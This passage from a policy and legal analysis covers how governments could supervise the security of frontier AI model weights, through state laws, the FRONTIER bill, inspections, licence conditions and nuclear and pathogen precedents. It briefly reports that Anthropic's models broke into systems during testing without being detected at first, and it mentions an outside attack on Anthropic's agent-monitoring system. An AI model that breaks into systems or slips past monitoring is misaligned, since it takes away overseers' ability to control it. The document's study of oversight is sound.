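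The definition of an incident is a more serious weakness. In California, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads all three state laws as requiring actual harm. In the hypothetical case, the developer could discover the theft on the day it happened and have no duty under SB 53 to report it as a critical incident until the attack on the hospitals injured someone, months later. Even then, the developer would have to realise that the attackers had used its model. The European code is much better on this point because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a theft, and a supervisor can help contain a theft only if it hears about it early.

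California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The law does not create an inspectorate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the approach trusts companies to design their own safeguards but gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. In November 2026, the report described basic choices that California still had to make, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. The state seems to have done more so far to set up its supervision than to carry it out.

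In a dispute with another country, the United States could cite all three laws once they are in force, because a U.S. state government's conduct counts as the country's own. Its case would be stronger with them than with the federal order alone. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would suspend the state laws for three years and replace them with federal rules. If Congress suspended the state laws without passing an equivalent, the United States would have less supervision to cite than it has now.

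### Britain and China

Much of Google DeepMind is in the United Kingdom, although its parent company is American. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, calls on developers to identify, track and protect their assets, including models, and to secure the infrastructure they run on. The code is voluntary and has no fines of its own. The government's AI Security Institute, which describes itself as separate from any regulator, tests leading models by agreement with the developers. Its staff have considerable expertise and may well learn a lot about a company's security through this work, but the institute cannot order the company to change anything.

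China has wider powers of inspection on paper. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require security assessments for publicly available services that could influence opinion, and oblige providers to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. They mainly regulate the content these services give the public. The Cybersecurity Law covers the protection of computer systems, and 2018 rules from the Ministry of Public Security let police enter machine rooms and test networks remotely. Amendments to the law that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum fine for the gravest security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. None of these rules singles out model weights, which many leading Chinese developers publish.

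### Can a secret arrangement show diligence?

Much of American and British supervision relies on agreements with companies. In May 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, including in classified settings, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The Seabed Disputes Chamber's objections to a state relying on a contract with its own company also apply to these agreements.

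A foreign government worried about a developer's security cannot invoke the Commerce Department's agreements, and it cannot check what a framework requires if only participating companies may read it. Axios wrote in August that American allies outside the process would have to guess how the administration meant to carry out the policy. No authority can enforce a voluntary framework against a developer that lawfully declines to take part.

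The United States does not belong to the treaty the Chamber was interpreting, but the reasoning about enforcement and outside verification does not depend on the treaty's wording. Although the order is more than a contract, because it is public and directs federal agencies to act, it obliges only those agencies.

Governments still have good reasons for secrecy. A detailed test of hacking ability is partly a guide to hacking. If the government published the threshold for a covered model, developers could tune their models to score just below it. A public account of how a company stores its weights would help thieves, and companies are likely to admit more weaknesses to officials who keep them confidential. The EU relies on confidentiality too. It did not name the developers it questioned about security in August, and the AI Office promises to keep whistleblowers' reports confidential.

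These reasons justify keeping test questions, inspection findings and network diagrams secret, but not which companies the rules cover, what those companies have agreed to do, or who can act if they fail. Smaller American developers object to secrecy about the second group because, as Nolan reports, critics fear that Washington is quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake.

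A state can also reveal secret supervision later. If a victim country sued over stolen weights, the United States could show the judges classified inspection records under seal. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice expected a respondent to help by providing the evidence it held. But such records would help only if officials had inspected the developers' security, and the published accounts of the framework describe no inspections. The EU's approach is more defensible. It publishes its rules and powers but keeps companies' answers confidential, so another government can at least see what the supervisor is supposed to do and ask whether it has done it.

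## What would inspections have to examine, and who should carry them out?

The EU's supervisor can ask a developer for documents about its security, but it has no power to send anyone to inspect the servers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report by researchers from METR, Oxford, Stanford and other institutions, found that outsiders lack reliable ways to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security. An inspector would check those claims by examining the company's machines and records and interviewing its staff.

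The nearest precedent comes from a private body and concerns a different kind of security. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning that the outsider had access much like an employee's. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. It called one "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, so a reader of Anthropic's written policies would almost certainly have missed it.

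### From the inventory to the repair

An inspection of weight security would start with the developer's list of every copy of the weights. These usually include versions saved during training, copies on the machines that answer users, backups, and perhaps copies at a cloud company or with outside testers. The inspector would check that each listed copy has the protection it should have, and would search the machines for copies the developer left off the list.

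Only the check that starts from the machines and works back to the list could find the forgotten server in the hypothetical case. Picking machines at random would work poorly, since a sample of 100 servers out of 10,000 has a 1% chance of including any particular one. Because weight files are so large, the inspector would do better to watch the company search all its storage for very large files, then compare the storage searched with the company's purchase records and rental bills. Even a thorough search cannot show that no other copy exists, because it will not reach an employee's own equipment or a copy that a thief has already taken.

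The inspector would then ask who can read each copy and compare the answer with the staff list. This comparison is useful because companies often forget to remove access when people change jobs. The access list must include software as well as people. Charnock and colleagues note that developers increasingly give their most capable models safety-critical internal tasks, and an AI agent with broad permissions may be able to reach files that most engineers cannot.

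Access logs show who used these rights. An inspector can test the logs by asking an authorised employee to open a protected file and checking whether the event appears. But the logs don't show whether an engineer copied a file for work or for a foreign government, and a skilled intruder may have altered them. If the company deletes its logs after three months, a yearly inspection can check only the last three months of access.

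Staff vetting is harder to inspect because the inspector can check only the procedure. The inspector can use records to establish whether the company checked the background of everyone with access, repeated the checks, and acted on what it found, but not to predict who will take a bribe. Unlike a company, the state can compare names with police and intelligence files.

Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, so part of the inspection has to happen in buildings the developer does not own, and the developer's contracts need to give the inspector a right to enter. If the data centre is in another country, the home state's officials cannot inspect it without that country's consent. The supervisor may then have to choose between accepting another authority's report and telling the developer to keep its weights elsewhere. An inspector can check locks, guards, visitor records and the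 separation between customers, but can rarely tell whether a manufacturer delivered a chip with a hidden defect.

These checks show what protection the company has set up, and an authorised attack exercise tests whether it works. The company and the supervisor agree on limits, and a team of testers then tries to reach a dummy file that is protected like the real weights. Reaching the file proves that a weakness exists, but how much a failed attempt shows depends on the testers' skill and the time they had. If a small team failed for three weeks, that would be decent evidence of protection against criminals (SL3 on RAND's scale) but very weak evidence of protection against a leading intelligence service (SL5). The exercise should also record whether the company's security staff noticed the testers, since a company that stops an intruder without noticing may not stop the next one.

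Incident records have a similar limit. An inspector can compare the company's internal reports with those it sent to the supervisor. An incident that appears only in the internal reports is a serious finding. But a company with no recorded incidents may be well protected or unable to detect them. Charnock and colleagues note that the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing initially went undetected.

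In the last step, the inspector returns to earlier findings and tests each repair instead of accepting the company's note that it was made, because a repair can fail or a later change to the system can undo it. Finding the same weakness in three successive reports suggests a management problem more than a technical one.

### How often?

If unannounced visits come every *T* days and a security lapse lasting *d* days is equally likely to begin at any point between two visits, the chance that a visit falls within the lapse is *d/T*, up to a maximum of 1. A yearly visit will therefore coincide with a 60-day lapse 16% of the time (60/365), and a quarterly visit will do so 66% of the time (60/91).

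Catching a lapse is not the same as preventing a theft, since the visit may come on the lapse's last day. A better measure is how long the weights remain exposed. When *d* is shorter than *T*, a visit that falls within the lapse cuts it short by half its length on average, so the average saving is *d*²/2*T* days. When *d* is longer than *T*, the lapse lasts *T*/2 days on average before an inspector arrives. For a 60-day lapse, this gives:

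| Visits | Chance that a visit falls within the lapse | Average days of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 60 |
| Yearly | 16% | 55 |
| Quarterly | 66% | 40 |
| Monthly | 100% | 15 |

Quarterly visits catch two-thirds of lapses but remove only a third of the exposure. They reduce exposure far more when lapses are long. If nothing else would ever reveal the forgotten server, it would stay exposed for six months on average with yearly visits and a month and a half with quarterly visits.

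These figures are optimistic because they assume that the inspector always recognises the lapse and that the company repairs it the same day. If inspectors notice only half of the lapses, the chance that a quarterly visit exposes a 60-day lapse falls to 33%. Repeated visits may not help, because an inspector who relies on the same incomplete list of servers every quarter will miss the same server each time.

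The calculation also assumes that the company cannot time its lapses. But a visit every 91 days is easy to predict, even if unannounced, and a company could tidy up beforehand. The supervisor could instead choose its dates at random, with an average of one visit a quarter. The chance that a visit falls during the lapse is then 1 − e^(−*d/T*), or 48%, because some visits will come close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. One visit on a random day in each quarter is a good compromise, with a chance of *r* − *r*³/6, where *r* = *d/T*, or 61%.

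A state with few developers can staff these inspections. If five inspectors spent two weeks at each of six developers every quarter, they would use 240 working weeks a year, or about five and a half full-time jobs. Preparation and reports might double that. A dozen people is a small inspectorate, even compared with the EU's AI Office. But security specialists good enough for the job are scarce, and the developers can pay them more.

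Inspectors could not realistically visit often enough to catch lapses that last a few hours, such as a misconfigured server that someone fixes the same afternoon. The supervisor would have to rely on the company's automatic monitoring to detect these, and use its visits to test whether the monitoring works.

### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

The United States already inspects private companies that hold things other people might steal or attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety agency, has long stationed inspectors at power plants full time, usually two or more at each. Its regulations require a plant with one reactor to provide rent-free office space for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff, with 250 square feet as a guide. The plant must also give inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and ensure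 that nobody announces an inspector's arrival to the staff.

A resident inspector reduces *T* in the formula to about a day, but only for what the inspector looks at. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years even though the plant had resident inspectors.

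Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the NRC must also test each plant's security at least once every three years with mock attacks, in which a team plays the attackers and the plant's guards try to stop it. At that interval, a 60-day lapse would coincide with a mock attack only about 5% of the time, so these exercises are of little use for catching temporary lapses. They are good for finding permanent weaknesses, such as a defence plan that does not work.

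Congress also told the NRC to deal with conflicts of interest in these exercises, because in 2004 the industry's trade association had hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded many of the plants, to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut was in effect testing its own guards. An AI supervisor could easily make the same mistake, because the firms best qualified to attack a developer's systems may also sell it security services.

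Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens are supervised more lightly. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it holds any listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Registrations and access approvals last at most three years. The laboratory must inspect itself every year, and federal inspectors may come without notice. It must keep an inventory of what it stores long term and report a theft or loss immediately.

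Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than nuclear fuel does. An official can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing, but a thief can grow a new culture from a trace of a pathogen, just as a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place. So a correct inventory does not prove that nothing has been stolen. An inventory can also omit things, such as a forgotten server or an old vial. In July 2014 government scientists found vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health near Washington. Smallpox was on the government's list, but nobody had declared these vials, so an inspector working from the inventory had no reason to look for them.

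A home state with a handful of developers would do better to follow the nuclear system on how closely to inspect and the laboratory system on what to examine. The NRC covers dozens of plants with resident staff, so half a dozen companies should be manageable. The supervisor should adopt two measures from the laboratory system, background checks run by the government and immediate reporting of any loss. It should hold attack exercises more often than every three years, because developers rebuild their systems far more often than power companies rebuild reactors.

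### Federal examiners inside the company

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper published in November 2026, proposes applying the nuclear system to AI. It calls for teams of independent federal examiners at the companies that develop the most advanced models. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft and misuse. Several federal agencies and the national laboratories would first define hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, and publish them within six months. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

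This is closer to the vigilance that courts describe than anything now in force in the United States, because public officials would inspect the safeguards themselves and could compare them with a public standard. The paper leaves out much that a statute would need. It gives no number of examiners and does not specify what they could order a company to do. Supervision would not be very effective if an examiner who found the forgotten server could only write a memo about it.

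In a scenario by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), resident examiners follow the daily work of an imaginary developer called Unicorn. A separate team from a national laboratory arrives when Unicorn is 45 days from using a new model internally. Each specialist on the team tests one kind of risk at every developer, so they can compare companies, which residents cannot. The scenario is about testing models, but the same division would suit weight security. Residents could monitor access rights and repairs, and the travelling team could run attack exercises. The scenario also gives the laboratory special hiring and pay powers, a sensible response to the shortage of experts if Congress pays for it.

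Developers can fairly object that every inspector is another person a spy could bribe, or whose laptop could be hacked. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, addresses this danger. Charnock and colleagues cite it for the point that an attacker who takes over an outsider's access might steal the weights, remove a model's safety controls or insert hidden flaws.

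The danger is greatest when outsiders connect remotely, and working on site reduces it. Charnock and colleagues collect precedents for this from other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, the opposing side reads secret source code on the owner's secured computers, and nobody may take a copy away. Developers could also supply the devices that inspectors use, escort the inspectors and log what they do.

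Inspecting weight security has a further advantage over testing the model, because the inspector never needs to hold the weights. The findings are a greater concern, since a government archive of unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer would be an excellent target for attackers. The supervisor would have to protect this archive about as well as the developers protect their models. Alternatively, the supervisor could keep only a summary and leave the technical details at the company until the weaknesses are repaired, although this would give the company more control over the evidence.

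On-site work also produces information that nobody requested. In a 2025 paper on compliance reviews, cited by Charnock and colleagues, Homewood and colleagues observed that employees may tell a visiting reviewer things they would not put in a formal document, including worries they have not raised with management. These conversations may be the most useful part of the visit for a supervisor looking for a server that management has forgotten, though the company's lawyers may see them as leaks.

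Residents who spend years at one company can also come to see its problems as management does, and may hope to work there later. The NRC has dealt with the first problem by moving its residents to another site after several years. For the risk that residents hope to be hired, Charnock and colleagues point to American banking law, which makes certain senior examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A longer wait would protect independence better but would also discourage good applicants in a field that is already short of people. One year seems a reasonable place to start.

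### Private evaluators

Private evaluators already have some of the access that federal examiners would need. After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive committed to an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They focus on companies' internal use of AI and list protecting model weights as a possible extension.

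The visit to OpenAI shows the limits of access by invitation. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo Research, another organisation that tests models, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

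Compliance reviews, the subject of Homewood and colleagues' paper, are narrower because the outside reviewer checks only whether a company follows its own safety framework. This helps a state whose law requires such a framework, as California's does, but a company with modest promises can pass easily. The reviews also take up the time of the company's engineers, security staff and lawyers, which matters more to a small developer than to Google.

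A state could not rely on voluntary assessments as its own supervision, because a company that invites an evaluator in can also end the visit. Charnock and colleagues mention contract clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. They add that voluntary assessments may expose participating companies to legal and reputational risk, while companies that stay out avoid it. The developer with the weakest security would have the most to lose from accepting an evaluator, and nothing would require it to accept one.

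### The FRONTIER bill

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make private evaluation a legal duty. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill, whose text is dated 22 July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it with a summary. The two had released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026).

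The bill has three tiers. Each higher tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, and a company must meet both financial tests, measured over the previous three years, to enter one of the upper two. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives these thresholds:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
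| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The double test leaves a gap in weight security. A start-up that has spent billions on a powerful model but has hardly begun to sell it would be in the lowest tier, with no duty to have a framework or an audit, even though its low revenue would not make the model less attractive to thieves. The official in charge could not close this gap by regulation, because the bill lets them raise the thresholds but not lower them.

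This official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which must cover how a company protects unpublished weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers would therefore have less freedom to write their own standard than they have under the state laws.

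The bill also defines incidents much better than California does. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody has been hurt, and any frontier developer must report it within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. If the company in the hypothetical case noticed the theft, it would have to report it months before the attack on the hospitals.

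Each year, a large developer would hire an outside auditor and would have to give it access to the records, staff and systems it needs. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer may impose security rules, such as limits on note-taking or a requirement to review material on its premises. The auditor would report whether the company has substantially complied with its framework, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls.

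The bill is unclear about which version of the audit report the government would see. One clause has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and another gives access to a redacted version on request. But a general clause on redactions requires the company to send an unredacted copy of whatever it publishes with redactions. A company would black out the details of a security weakness, so Congress should make clear that the government must receive the unredacted copy.

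A very large developer would also retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. An auditor checks whether the company did what its framework promises, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's practice are good enough, including for models used only internally. The verifier would have access to unredacted material and would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. Simultaneous reporting is a good safeguard because the company cannot negotiate over a finding before the government hears of it. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

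Reports every six months do not necessarily involve inspecting the servers that often. If they did, the formula would give a 33% chance of an inspection falling during a 60-day lapse. The bill leaves inspection methods to each verifier's plan, which the Under Secretary must approve. The Under Secretary could make unannounced checks and attack exercises a condition of approval, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to do so.

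The "good enough" standard may also be too loose for securing model weights. A verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A company with a very useful model could argue that its benefits outweigh the risk from poorly stored weights. A minimum requirement tied to a level on RAND's scale would be easier to inspect.

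The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order, and these could include secure storage of the model's file, since suspension alone does not make it harder to steal.

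Fines would reach $1 million per violation of the rules on transparency, audits and verification, and $10 million per violation of an emergency order. Each day would count as a separate violation. Wilful breaches of an order would also be a crime. Large developers operating without a current registration would be fined $10,000 a day, a negligible amount for any of them.

Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. All unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, so its supporters will probably have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the shape of their AI legislation is still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It helps that Trahan will be in the majority. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for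 catastrophic AI risks. Democrats have just won control of six more state governments, and some Democrats may not want to give up that power.

### Would the verifiers be independent?

Under the bill, a developer hires its own verifier. Only a few companies would be in the top tier, so a verifier might depend on one or two customers for most of its income and have good reason to please them.

The bill has several defences against this. Applicants for a licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate repair that the developer did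 not carry out. This last rule is clever because a verifier that stays silent about a weakness risks its licence. But it may also produce very long reports, since listing every conceivable weakness protects the verifier better than reporting only the important ones.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for similar protections in voluntary arrangements. It says evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Neither the letter nor the bill solves the basic problem that companies choose their own examiners. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers to companies and pay the verifiers from a fund to which all very large developers contribute. Verifiers could then be strict without losing business, because developers could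 no longer shop for a lenient one.

Requiring verifiers to be independent also makes it harder to find competent ones. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified to do this work, and many of the people who understand how a frontier developer stores its weights have worked for one. If the Under Secretary decided that none of these people counted as independent, there might be nobody left to license. The bill allows verifiers to subcontract specialised parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, which should make it easier to bring in security firms from outside the AI industry.

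### Can a state delegate its vigilance?

International law does not seem to require that inspectors be civil servants. The Seabed opinion left the choice of measures to the state. Supervision by a licensed verifier with a statutory right of access would also be very different from the private contract that the Chamber rejected, because the verifier's powers would be public and the government could enforce them.

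Delegating inspections does not relieve the state of responsibility, however. Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility treats a private body's conduct as the state's own when the law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority and it acts in that capacity. A verifier that could order a company to move its weights would probably meet this test, so the state would be responsible for the verifier's negligence. A verifier under the FRONTIER bill probably would not, because its role is to assess, recommend and refer. The United States would then answer only for its own officials' conduct, including how they chose the verifiers and what they did with the reports.

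The Under Secretary's office would still need enough expertise to notice a poor report and enough staff to read every report. The bill requires a review of every incident report from a developer, but its official summary describes no power for the government's own staff to inspect a developer's servers. Without that power, the Under Secretary could check a verifier's work only by reading more documents or asking another verifier.

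Uruguay's supervision of the pulp mill is a better model because the environmental directorate took its own samples instead of relying on the company's reports. A supervisor of AI developers could leave most of the work to verifiers but send its own staff to repeat one inspection a year at each company, unannounced and without having read the verifier's latest report. This would check both the developer and the verifier, since the officials might find a server that the verifier missed.

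## Which licence conditions would make supervision continuous?

Between inspections, a supervisor knows little about a developer's security beyond what the company reports. A licence can narrow this gap, because the company's permission to operate then depends on conditions that apply every day, including duties to report changes and break-ins as they happen. Governments also use weaker forms of authorisation:

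| Form | What the company must do | When it may start | If its security later fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give its name and basic details | As soon as it has registered | The registration stands |
| Notification | Tell the authority about an activity | At once, or after a waiting period | The notification stands |
| Prior approval | Show that it meets the requirements | When the authority agrees | The approval stands, and the authority needs some other power to intervene |
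| Licence | Show that it meets the requirements, and keep meeting them | When the authority agrees | The authority can change, suspend or revoke the licence |

The labels can mislead. American laboratories "register" to hold dangerous pathogens, but the registration is really a licence, because they may not hold the pathogens without it and must renew it. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law proposes a hybrid in which the government would evaluate the most capable models before release, but the evaluators could only recommend changes. A company would have to wait for the evaluation but would not need permission to release the model.

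### What a licence adds to inspection

A developer subject only to inspection may carry on until an official finds something wrong. A licence requires the developer to prove that its security is adequate before it trains or stores a dangerous model. In the hypothetical case, the company would have had to submit an inventory of its copies and explain how it had compiled the list. Someone would therefore have had to search for copies, though they might still have missed the forgotten server.

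A licence that expires can also stop an insecure developer when officials do nothing. If the developer cannot prove its security again, it has to stop when the licence runs out, whether or not anyone at the ministry has read the inspector's report. With inspections alone, it could continue as before if the report went unread.

Licensing also affects the state's own legal position. The commentary on the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm explains that a duty to require authorisation obliges a state to find out whether risky activities are taking place in its territory. A government that has licensed a developer can hardly claim later that it did not know what the company was doing, so a careless licence is a legal risk for the state that issues it. The European Court of Human Rights faulted Turkey for letting the Istanbul rubbish tip operate below the country's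 own standards.

### The nuclear treaties

The fullest legal model for such a licence comes from nuclear power. Governments drew up the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, according to the IAEA (2024), the UN-linked agency for nuclear energy. Article 7 obliges each party to maintain a legal framework that provides for:

- national safety requirements;
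- a licensing system, with a ban on operating a plant without a licence;
- inspection and assessment, to check that plants comply with the rules and the terms of their licences;
- enforcement of those rules and terms, "including suspension, modification or revocation".

The convention deals with accidents at civil power plants. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* covers theft and sabotage, which makes it closer to the problem of stolen weights, but it is less firm about licensing. It requires each party to have a legal framework and a competent authority. Licensing, inspection and sanctions appear only in a list of principles, which parties apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The relevant principle allows "licensing or other procedures to grant authorization", so a licence as such is not required, and it calls for "effective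 sanctions" without mentioning suspension.

Both treaties call for a regulator with enough authority, expertise, money and staff, and for its work to be kept separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. An AI supervisor could easily fail an equivalent test. The FRONTIER bill, for example, would put its Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

International enforcement of the safety convention is mild. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention", and the parties mainly review each other's reports at meetings held at least every three years. The convention is a better guide to what a national licensing law should contain than to how other countries could make a reluctant government apply one.

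### Company, data centre, training run or model?

A nuclear licence covers a plant, which stays where it is. Weights move, so it is less obvious what an AI licence should cover.

Licensing data centres would make inspection simple but could miss a copy stored anywhere else. Licensing training runs would put the check at the best moment, before the weights exist, but the weights remain after the run ends a few months later. Licensing each model would let the supervisor fit the rules to the danger each one poses, but developers keep producing new versions, and a licence based on a model's behaviour would soon be out of date. Just Security makes this point about drug-style approval, noting that a drug has a known formula, while a model behaves differently after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) or when someone connects it to other systems. Storage rules have less of this problem,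 because the supervisor can require the same protection for a fine-tuned copy as for the original.

The best choice is probably to license the company, with an annex that lists its approved storage sites and the security level each model requires. Only the company can account for all copies of its models, and the annex lets the supervisor treat an old chatbot differently from a new model that can break into power stations. A large new training run would trigger a review of the annex. Cloud companies and outside testers that hold copies would need their own licences or to be covered by the developer's.

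The licence also needs a rule on when a model leaves the annex. Under the nuclear safety convention, a plant remains a "nuclear installation" until the operator has permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a decommissioning programme. An AI model could likewise stay on the licence until the developer had accounted for and deleted every copy, or until the supervisor agreed that the model was no longer dangerous. Companies forget about servers when they drop unused ones from their records, and this rule would stop a developer from dropping an old model just because it had stopped using it.

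### Seven conditions

The nuclear treaties leave the details to national law. A workable licence for an AI developer could contain the following conditions. The deadlines are judgement calls, and a supervisor might reasonably choose others.

| Condition | Draft term | Lapse it would prevent or expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security level | SL3 for every covered model, and SL4 for any model likely to be able to break into well-defended networks largely by itself. The protection must be in place before training starts. | A model that outgrows its protection |
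| Storage sites | No copy goes to a new site, cloud company or outside tester without written approval. The supervisor decides within 10 working days. | A copy missing from the inventory |
| Material changes | 14 days' notice of changes to access rules, monitoring, cloud contracts or ownership, and before any AI agent gains access to the weights. The developer reports urgent repairs within a day. | A safeguard that disappears between visits |
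| Intrusions | A first report within 24 hours of reasonable grounds to suspect that an intruder reached a system holding weights, and a fuller one within five days. | A theft that the company conceals or tries to handle alone |
| Inspectors' access | Entry without notice to sites, logs and staff, including at cloud companies. | Tidying up before a visit |
| Corrections | 48 hours for an exposed copy, 14 days for other serious weaknesses and 90 days for the rest. | A known weakness that nobody repairs |
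| Renewal | The licence expires after 12 months unless the developer proves its security again. | Slow decline, or protection that attackers have overtaken |

The security level is the hardest condition to get right. The 2005 nuclear amendment calls for a "graded approach" that considers the current threat, how attractive the material is to thieves and what they could do with it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would base AI hazard levels on the US Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes three tiers. Low-risk models would remain unregulated, intermediate ones would need safety evaluations and secrecy for their weights, and high-risk ones would need government-audited data centres and staff with security clearances.

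A supervisor can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, but secure data centres take years to build, as Arnold points out, while models improve within months. If the rules required SL4 only once tests showed that a model needed it, the developer would keep the model's weights in an SL3 data centre until an SL4 one was ready. The supervisor should therefore set the level before training, based on the previous model's results and the size of the planned run, and test the new model during training. If it proves more capable than expected, the developer should pause the run until the required protection is in place.

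Applying SL4 to existing models immediately would probably stop much of the industry, if the speaker at FAR.AI was right that most developers were only just reaching SL3. Article 6 of the nuclear safety convention deals with a similar problem, that of old reactors. It requires a prompt review of existing plants and urgent improvements where necessary. If a plant cannot reach the standard, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, though the timing may take energy needs and economic effects into account. A licence for AI developers could set a similar transition with a fixed end date. RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so a legislature that required it for some future model might in effect be banning the model, and should say so openly.

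The rule on storage sites would make every unapproved copy a violation in itself, so an inspector who found one would not have to argue about how well the company had protected it. An engineer could still forget a server. The supervisor's own deadline also matters, because engineers who wait weeks for approval will be tempted to make copies without it.

The 24-hour deadline for reporting intrusions is stricter than the 72 hours in the FRONTIER bill or the five days in the European code. One reason is that the state may owe other countries a prompt warning, which it cannot give until the developer reports the intrusion. The 2005 nuclear amendment requires a party to inform states that appear to be concerned about a theft as soon as possible, and the International Law Commission's 2001 articles require notice of an emergency "without delay". The condition should not cover every failed attempt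 to guess a password, because the supervisor would receive too many reports to review.

A supervisor with few inspectors should start by setting short deadlines for correcting lapses. A lapse that only an inspector would notice lasts, on average, half the interval between visits plus the time the company takes to repair it. With quarterly visits, a company that takes 90 days over repairs leaves the weights exposed for about 136 days. A 48-hour deadline would reduce that to about 48 days. Cutting a day from the repair time shortens the exposure by a full day, while cutting a day from the interval between visits shortens it by only half a day.

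Yearly renewal is frequent compared with the three-year limit for pathogen laboratories, but AI models, unlike pathogens, improve every few months. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that pace, performance would increase eightfold during a one-year licence and about 500-fold during a three-year licence. Performance in this sense is only a rough guide to danger, but a security assessment from three years earlier would be out of date.

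### Suspension when the weights already exist

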